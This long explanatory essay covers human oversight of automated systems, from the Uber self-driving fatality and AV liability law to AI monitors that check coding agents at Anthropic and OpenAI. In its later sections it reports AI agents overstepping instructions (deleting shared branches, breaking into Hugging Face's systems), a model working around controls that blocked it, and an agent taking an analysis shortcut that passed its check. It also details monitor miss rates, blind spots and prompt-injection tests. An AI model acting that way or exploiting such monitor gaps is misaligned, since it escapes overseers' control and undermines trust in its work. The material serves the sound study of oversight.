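The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

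Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alert sounded only when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Even then the car did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could still prevent a collision, not when it could only make one less severe.

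The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

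Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap over the same stretch of road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

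Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. Vasquez had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. If she was reading work messages, her employer would bear more of the responsibility for the distraction, but no trial tested her lawyers' claim.

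### What the company had changed

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this increased the remaining operator's work and removed someone who could have noticed a danger or reminded the operator to watch the road.

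Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but its managers rarely looked at the recordings. Their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that operators used their phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety management.

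The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Streaming a show is more deliberate than gradually checking less often, but few people would look away for 26.5 seconds while steering a car themselves.

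Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, switched on Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay, and installed cameras that raised an alert when the operator looked away. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. Uber made these changes in nine months, so it could have put most of the missing safeguards in place earlier.

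### Who was prosecuted

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor reviewing the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Polk recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had given her a second job, recording events on a tablet, but she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, so that job does not explain why she was looking down.

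The criminal case ended with one conviction, although the official investigation had found serious faults in how the company ran its tests. By contrast, after the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted managers at the air traffic company for how they had staffed the control room.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name *moral crumple zone* to cases in which people hold someone responsible for an automated system's action even though that person had only limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can arise without anyone intending to scapegoat the operator.

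Operators attract blame partly because their mistakes are easy to find. Investigators could time Vasquez's mistake to within a second, and a camera had filmed it. The company contributed through many decisions that different people made over several months, each for a technical or commercial reason. At Three Mile Island, too, the operators' mistake was easier to find than the flaws in design and training behind it.

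Vasquez is an imperfect example of Elish's crumple zone, because she had limited but real control. She could have braked at any time, and the NTSB thought she would have had time to prevent the crash if she had been watching. Elish's idea still applies if Vasquez deserved some of the blame but also took blame that belonged to others.

Excusing every supervisor when monitoring fails would be a mistake, because people who know they will face no consequences have less reason to watch. But it is difficult to preserve this incentive by holding supervisors liable without letting companies treat that liability as a substitute for safeguards.

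### A jury divides the blame

Courts usually treat the person behind the wheel of a partly automated car as its driver. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people, and prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case of its kind. A civil court can divide responsibility by percentage, which a criminal charge against one person cannot do.

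A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing Electrek, on 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to reach for his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

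The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs argue on appeal that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tesla was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. With compensation of $43 million, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million.

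Business groups also say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an obvious interest in the outcome. But only the manufacturer can change how every car monitors its driver, and if it were never held liable for crashes involving inattentive drivers, it would have little financial reason to do so.

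### Britain moves liability away from the user

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately. A company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, is then responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

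The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. Prosecutors cannot charge her with offences such as dangerous driving that arise from how the car drives itself. She remains responsible for other things, including insurance, and must take over when the car issues a *transition demand*. If she fails to respond in time, she loses her immunity for what follows, though the car must be able to deal safely with her failure. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

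The Act therefore removes both the duty to watch and the liability, which avoids holding someone responsible for a task people do badly. The hard part is handing control back to the user. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping lets a car begin an emergency stop if the driver hasn't responded to a demand to take over within 10 seconds, but distracted drivers often need about 27 seconds. A user who has been reading may take control, and become liable again, before she understands the traffic around her.

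The Act would not have helped Vasquez, because a car that needs someone to watch it does not qualify as self-driving. A safety driver in a British trial therefore keeps the ordinary duties of a driver, as does anyone using a system like Autopilot. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that could make people think it drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

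### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act keeps the human overseer but gives organisations duties towards her. Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Software that ranks job applicants, one of the Act's high-risk uses, can illustrate them:

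| Article 14 | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | She notices that it has begun rejecting nearly everyone over 50 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may accept a ranking just because the software produced it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 70 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She interviews someone the software ranked last |
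| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She suspends the software and reads the applications herself |

Few laws mention automation bias by name, but awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's study, students followed most of the wrong instructions their automated aid gave them, even though they knew it made mistakes.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. The two people's errors may not be independent, though, since both look at the same photographs.

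Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

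An organisation that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Because the fines fall on the organisation, an employer cannot meet its duty just by naming an employee as overseer. The Act does not specify how many cases an overseer may have to review in an hour, or who compensates a victim. Compensation depends on other laws, including a revised EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

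The oversight duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety regulations, so Article 14 would not have directly governed a test car like Uber's.

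### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act requires effective oversight but does not define when a person can provide it. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The last column applies the conditions to Vasquez.

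| Condition | Meaning | The Uber operator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She has the means to intervene | Yes. She could brake or steer at any time |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and reduce it | In part. The road was lit and her view was clear, but she could not tell that the software was misclassifying Herzberg |
| Self-control | She is in charge of her own actions, for example not drunk or exhausted | Probably. Investigators found no sign of fatigue or drugs, though nobody tested her |
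| Fitting intentions | She is motivated to do the job properly | Apparently not, if she was watching a show |

On this reading, the oversight failed mainly because of Vasquez's intentions, which supports the prosecutor. But the answers depend on which moment is assessed. When the car sounded its alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, no operator would have had the causal power to prevent the crash. Only someone already watching could have met the first two conditions, so Uber's safety plan relied on continuous attention from one person, on a route Vasquez had driven 73 times in automated mode.

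Self-control is also less certain than the examples of drunkenness and fatigue suggest. Those are temporary states that a supervisor could check for at the start of a shift. But if the condition of self-control includes paying attention to a machine that rarely needs help, many sober, well-rested people would fail to meet it after half an hour.

An employer can influence all four conditions. A second person in the car, or a manager who regularly reviewed the recordings, would have made it harder for Vasquez to watch a show. The conditions predict whether oversight will work, but do not by themselves determine who is to blame if it fails. They are most useful before an accident, when an organisation can still find out which one is missing.

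### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks many rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes officials and the public more willing to accept algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair. When such an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

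Relying on a human reviewer can lead an agency to accept software it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agency refuses to use any software with an error rate above 1%. A supplier offers a program with a 5% error rate, and the agency accepts it because it expects a reviewer to catch nine errors out of ten, which would leave 0.5% of cases wrong. If she catches only a third, 3.3% of cases will be wrong. The reviewer has reduced the number of errors, but people are worse off than if the agency had never counted on her, because it would then have rejected the program.

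In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score decide the sentence. Judges' discretion thus helped to justify using a formula that neither they nor defendants could inspect.

Defenders of oversight rules accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues argue that when a person cannot oversee a system, one of the four conditions is usually missing, and an organisation can often supply it. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Automation* that oversight of medical AI requires real competence and independence, and that the formal presence of a human is not enough. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions build distrust of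 the overseers into the rules, for instance by requiring them to justify their decisions and having several people decide together.

Others reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that a human may also be there to explain a decision, to treat the person affected with dignity, or to slow a process down. A benefits officer who rarely finds a mistake in the software's calculations can still listen to someone whose circumstances the form did not cover. That is a good reason to keep her, but it is no reason to expect fewer errors. If a rule does not specify her purpose, people may assume that she serves all of these purposes.

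Faas and colleagues ran workshops that show how easily an organisation can create the kind of oversight Green criticises. They told participants that university rules required a human to check an AI's grading, then gave them 82 answers and 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The arrangement would still have formally satisfied a rule that merely required a human check. The workshops were a design exercise with a few small groups, so they cannot show how many errors such graders miss.

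Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and to submit both for public approval before it starts. Defenders of human oversight such as Sterz and Laux want something similar, but Green would require the agency to prove that the oversight works instead of promising to improve it. Green was writing about governments, but Uber could easily have met a similar demand. It already had recordings of its operators, and a few days spent watching them would probably have shown whether operators kept their eyes on the road when they were alone in the car.

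## AI systems that monitor AI agents, and their staged introduction

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. A programmer might ask one to fix a fault, and it will search the code, edit files and run commands, sometimes for hours. The usual safeguard has been to require the programmer's approval for each risky command. During 2026 two agent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, moved much of this checking to *AI monitors*, which read what an agent does and flag or block what looks harmful. Both companies have published evidence about how well their monitors work, as Green would ask of a government, but they produced or paid for most of it themselves.

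### From a command to a block

In one incident that Anthropic logged, a user told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, while others sit on a server shared with colleagues. The agent took the instruction to include the shared branches and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a monitor now handles such commands in place of most approval prompts.

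The monitor receives a record of the session that contains the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot influence the monitor to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The monitor does not check file reads. It also does not check edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them.

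For everything else, a language model makes a quick choice between blocking and allowing. Its threshold depends on the wording of its instructions, which tell it to lean towards blocking, rather than on a fixed limit like the pressure alarm's 10 bar. If the model chooses to block, it examines the same record again and reasons about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. If it still chooses to block, the command does not run. The agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. It stops and hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

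The second check reviews only the actions that the quick check flags, which reduces false alarms but can also clear real oversteps. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real oversteps. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

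In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a shared program) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the program's history.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Each day, the monitor flags nine harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, and misses one harmful action. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is below 1%.

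If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for six or seven people. Each reviewer sees about 160 flags in a shift, and only one or two of them mark harmful actions. If reviewers recognise 80% of those, they and the monitor together stop about seven of the ten harmful actions.

False alarms are less of a problem if the monitor blocks the action and the agent tries something else. Each one then takes a few seconds of computing and no human attention, so the company can set a lower threshold. At Anthropic's measured rates, a monitor would block about eight of the ten harmful actions and 4,000 harmless ones.

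Very few of those 4,000 blocks would reach a person. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.4% of actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, and an agent would need 5,000 actions on average to accumulate twenty false alarms. In practice they cluster, because an agent may retry a blocked action. The rule therefore brings in the user mainly when an agent keeps attempting what the monitor rejects. It does not alert anyone if the monitor wrongly allows a harmful action on the first attempt.

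### What the tests of auto mode measured

Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode. Its figures come from its own staff, from a research vendor it hired, and from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that users approve | 93%, later 97% | Anthropic |
| False alarms, 10,000 employee actions | 0.4% | Anthropic |
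| Misses, 52 real oversteps | 17% | Anthropic |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Misses, 1,053 planted commands | 11% by the monitor, 86% by people | Research vendor |
| Misses, artificial attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research with Anthropic |

The 17% is uncertain because the sample is so small. With 52 cases, the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 9% to 30%.

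Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the approval rate as a sign that people click without reading. The rate alone cannot establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more telling because it shows that they do push back on some kinds of request. Many have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain commands through.

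The planted commands are better evidence. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks with an agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. They refused 143 of the commands. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two objected, and the rest follows by subtraction:

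| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having one of these testers review commands alongside the monitor would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, which would hardly justify the tester's time.

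But these were paid testers in an artificial environment, with none of their own work at risk. A programmer protecting her company's database might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only correct detections, not false alarms.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect a vigilance decrement, but people who click quickly also see more prompts, so the testers who got that far may have been less careful from the start.

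Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure how common harm was across all sessions.

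In another test, the company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test could show very little about what the monitor added. The result for an OpenAI model is more informative about monitors in general. OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode cut the attack success rate from 19% to just under 6%, and OpenAI has since updated it.

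About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the monitor is useful. The monitor may be useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the monitor checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of a block.

The value of auto mode depends on what a user did before. A monitor that misses 17% of oversteps is a large improvement for someone who had switched off the checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

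### How OpenAI monitors its own research

OpenAI's published accounts deal mostly with agents inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI suspended access to the model after staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had not revealed. The existing controls checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable-looking actions that led to a result nobody would approve.

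OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor, but it gave no counts. Replays also test a monitor only on known failures.

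OpenAI took its monitoring further after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. Harmful actions outside a monitor's coverage count as misses, so a monitor that detects 90% of the harmful actions it covers, but covers only half of them, catches 45% overall.

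In the newer arrangement, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each *token*, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

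Under the 30-minute rule, anyone who wants to continue must justify doing so. FirstEnergy's operators worked under the opposite presumption in 2003 and carried on when their alarms were silent. OpenAI can use this rule because a training run, unlike an electricity grid, has a safe state.

### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number, and every time it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor or a researcher stops a job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses its later requests.

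The stop takes effect within 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of rechecking them for every request. OpenAI hopes to reduce this delay to zero. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three more actions in that time. Detecting a problem and deciding to stop the agent can take far longer. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, an alert could take up to 30 minutes and the staff's decision another 30, enough time for about 360 actions. A monitor that orders the stop itself avoids most of that wait. The monitors that accompany OpenAI's most advanced training runs can do so, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report by The Insider.

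If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, so the design is fail-safe, like a track circuit. The Insider reports that the rule first covered research on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days. It also reports that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system, which Control Room could not stop.

Failing safe protects against Control Room going down, but not against the monitor missing a danger while Control Room is working, as happened with the track circuit at Fort Totten. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a terminated job's other software may keep running, although it can get nothing more from the model. OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

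OpenAI also requires an approved *safety case* for every job in which a model acts as an agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Under this requirement, someone must write down why a job is safe before it starts, though the requirement's value depends on who approves the argument and how often they refuse.

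### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

The monitors described so far look for harmful actions. Someone, usually the person who asked for the work, still has to notice when an agent's work is harmless but wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each did six short tasks in which an agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent fault, which the check did not detect. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

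Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with available results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high for faulty solutions as for repaired ones, so asking people how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the faults. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

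Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a fault also takes time, so the difference does not show that participants would have caught the missed faults with five more minutes.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If it holds up, a single correct result is enough to undo the effect of a failure, and occasional mistakes may not keep supervisors alert. Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done.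 Both feedback and practice may have contributed to this improvement.

In all of these tasks, the participants could in principle have found the fault by testing the finished code. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, shows how even a correct result can hide a mistake. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

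Reviewing an agent's steps takes a lot of effort. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a short question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The user could have looked up the answer, whereas reading the messages at an ordinary speed would take about half an hour.

The laboratory's lead researcher had an easier check for another task, in which an agent classified moments of a fly's leg movement. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines on the plot did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check depends on his knowledge of how flies walk, and it can still miss a fault. For example, one programming language may number video frames from zero and another from one. If the agent confuses the two, every label shifts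 by a frame and the plot still looks right.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. They think developers too often provide only a pause button for intervening and leave the user to work out when to press it. Their evidence comes from close observation of a specialised setting, so it cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere. But a user with only a pause button is in much the same position as the Uber operator, who could brake at any time but had no way to know what the software had determined.

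### Which older lessons carry over

Several problems from older fields reappear almost unchanged. Harmful actions are rare, so most flags are false alarms. Reviewers can also face too many decisions. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. A hundred in an eight-hour day is about two every ten minutes, twice the recommended average for a refinery operator. A team that reviewed permission prompts the way plants review alarms would remove most of them, because a prompt that almost never warrants a refusal gives developers no useful information.

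Programmers who oversee AI agents also become complacent. They adopt rules that let commands through without a prompt for the same reason that Italian train drivers keep a finger on the button, which is that the signal has nearly always been unnecessary.

The analogy is weaker where it assumes that monitoring does not affect the process being monitored. Fitting a gauge does not change steam pressure, but an agent may behave differently if it sees signs that it is being checked. OpenAI reports that its long-running model sometimes worked around controls that had blocked it. Test results can therefore overstate a monitor's later performance, even if the monitor has not changed. The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so a long clean record is weaker evidence here than it would be for a pressure alarm. Airport security is the closest older parallel, since smugglers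 also look for gaps. Keeping some tests secret is a partial answer. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's revised monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never received, and the monitor caught about half of those it had missed before the revision.

An agent and its monitor may also share errors. In the version Anthropic described, a Claude model judged the actions of other Claude models. The misses Anthropic examined look like shared errors, because the agent had read a vague request as permission and the monitor read it the same way. But the testers' poor results on the commands the monitor allowed suggest that these could also be hard cases. As with voting channels, adding more monitors of the same kind would not remove shared errors. A model from another developer might help, but developers train their models on much of the same text.

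Both systems also change much faster than older equipment. TCAS took almost nine years to go from its first airline trials to regular service. Auto mode went from a preview in March 2026 to the default setting in August, and Anthropic replaced its leading models in between. Even an improvement can cause new misses. Anthropic's strengthened monitor missed about 2% of the attacks in Apollo's secret set that the earlier version had caught.

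The hardest difference to deal with is that a monitor's misses may never be discovered. An aircraft collision cannot be overlooked, and a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but a copied password or a wrong statistic may never be noticed. The 52 real oversteps in Anthropic's sample came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. A monitor may well miss those more often, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

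### Introducing an AI monitor in stages

Anthropic introduced auto mode gradually. It used its employees' actions as test data. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it then offered the mode to Team customers as a preview and advised them to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, while large organisations could still choose. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

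This sequence adds users in steps, which limits the damage from an early mistake. But breast screening researchers also compared separate judgements by people and software on the same live cases, as in ScreenTrustCAD. A company could do the same by running an AI monitor in shadow mode for some weeks, leaving the prompts in place and recording what the monitor would have blocked. The comparison would be most useful with reviewers who read carefully, since the testers' refusals would have revealed only 6 of the monitor's 116 misses. The company could also randomly assign new users to prompts or to the monitor, as MASAI assigned women to different ways of reading their mammograms, and count the harm in each group. That would remove the main doubt about Anthropic's comparison of real sessions.

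Planted test cases are easier to arrange here than for baggage screeners. The vendor planted one dangerous command in each session of its study, and a company could do this routinely. In the worked case, reviewers see 9 real dangers a day among about 1,009 flags. If the company added 20 test cases a day, it would have 600 results in a month, enough to measure the reviewers' combined hit rate to within about 3 percentage points. The test cases must be inert, and the software must reliably reveal them afterwards, or the company will have a false emergency like the one at Atlanta's airport.

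A computer can also test the monitor itself on thousands of planted cases. It could run 3,000 in an afternoon, while the pressure vessel would take 750 years to produce as many real dangers. Artificial cases may be too easy, though. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of artificial cases and 17% of real ones. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the gap suggests that artificial cases are easier but doesn't prove it.

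Checking a random sample of what the monitor allowed works well in many plants but would be almost useless here. In the worked case, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among nearly a million that it allows. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random each day would find a miss about once every three years. The reviewer would do better to check actions that the monitor nearly blocked and those that would do the most damage if harmful.

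Incident reports can reveal misses that sampling would not. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about errors and near-misses, and people who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have parts of a similar system. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, and OpenAI turned the failures it observed into new tests. But each company decides what to publish. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents insist on access to the relevant records and on independent review after a failure. Voluntary reports cannot provide a miss rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

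An organisation could use this to decide in advance when people may check less. Once the monitor's miss rate on planted cases stays below a set limit, the organisation might let it work alone on reversible actions, but still require human approval for deleting data or changing live systems. A new version of the agent or the monitor would have to pass the tests again before people could continue checking less. The organisation should also measure what its reviewers catch. If they refuse only one dangerous command in seven, as the testers did, removing them loses little protection.

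### How much to leave to the machines

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code without human constraints. They reasoned that the risk to people grows as users give up more control. Their examples include a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated a massive Soviet missile attack and people found the error by comparing independent warning systems.

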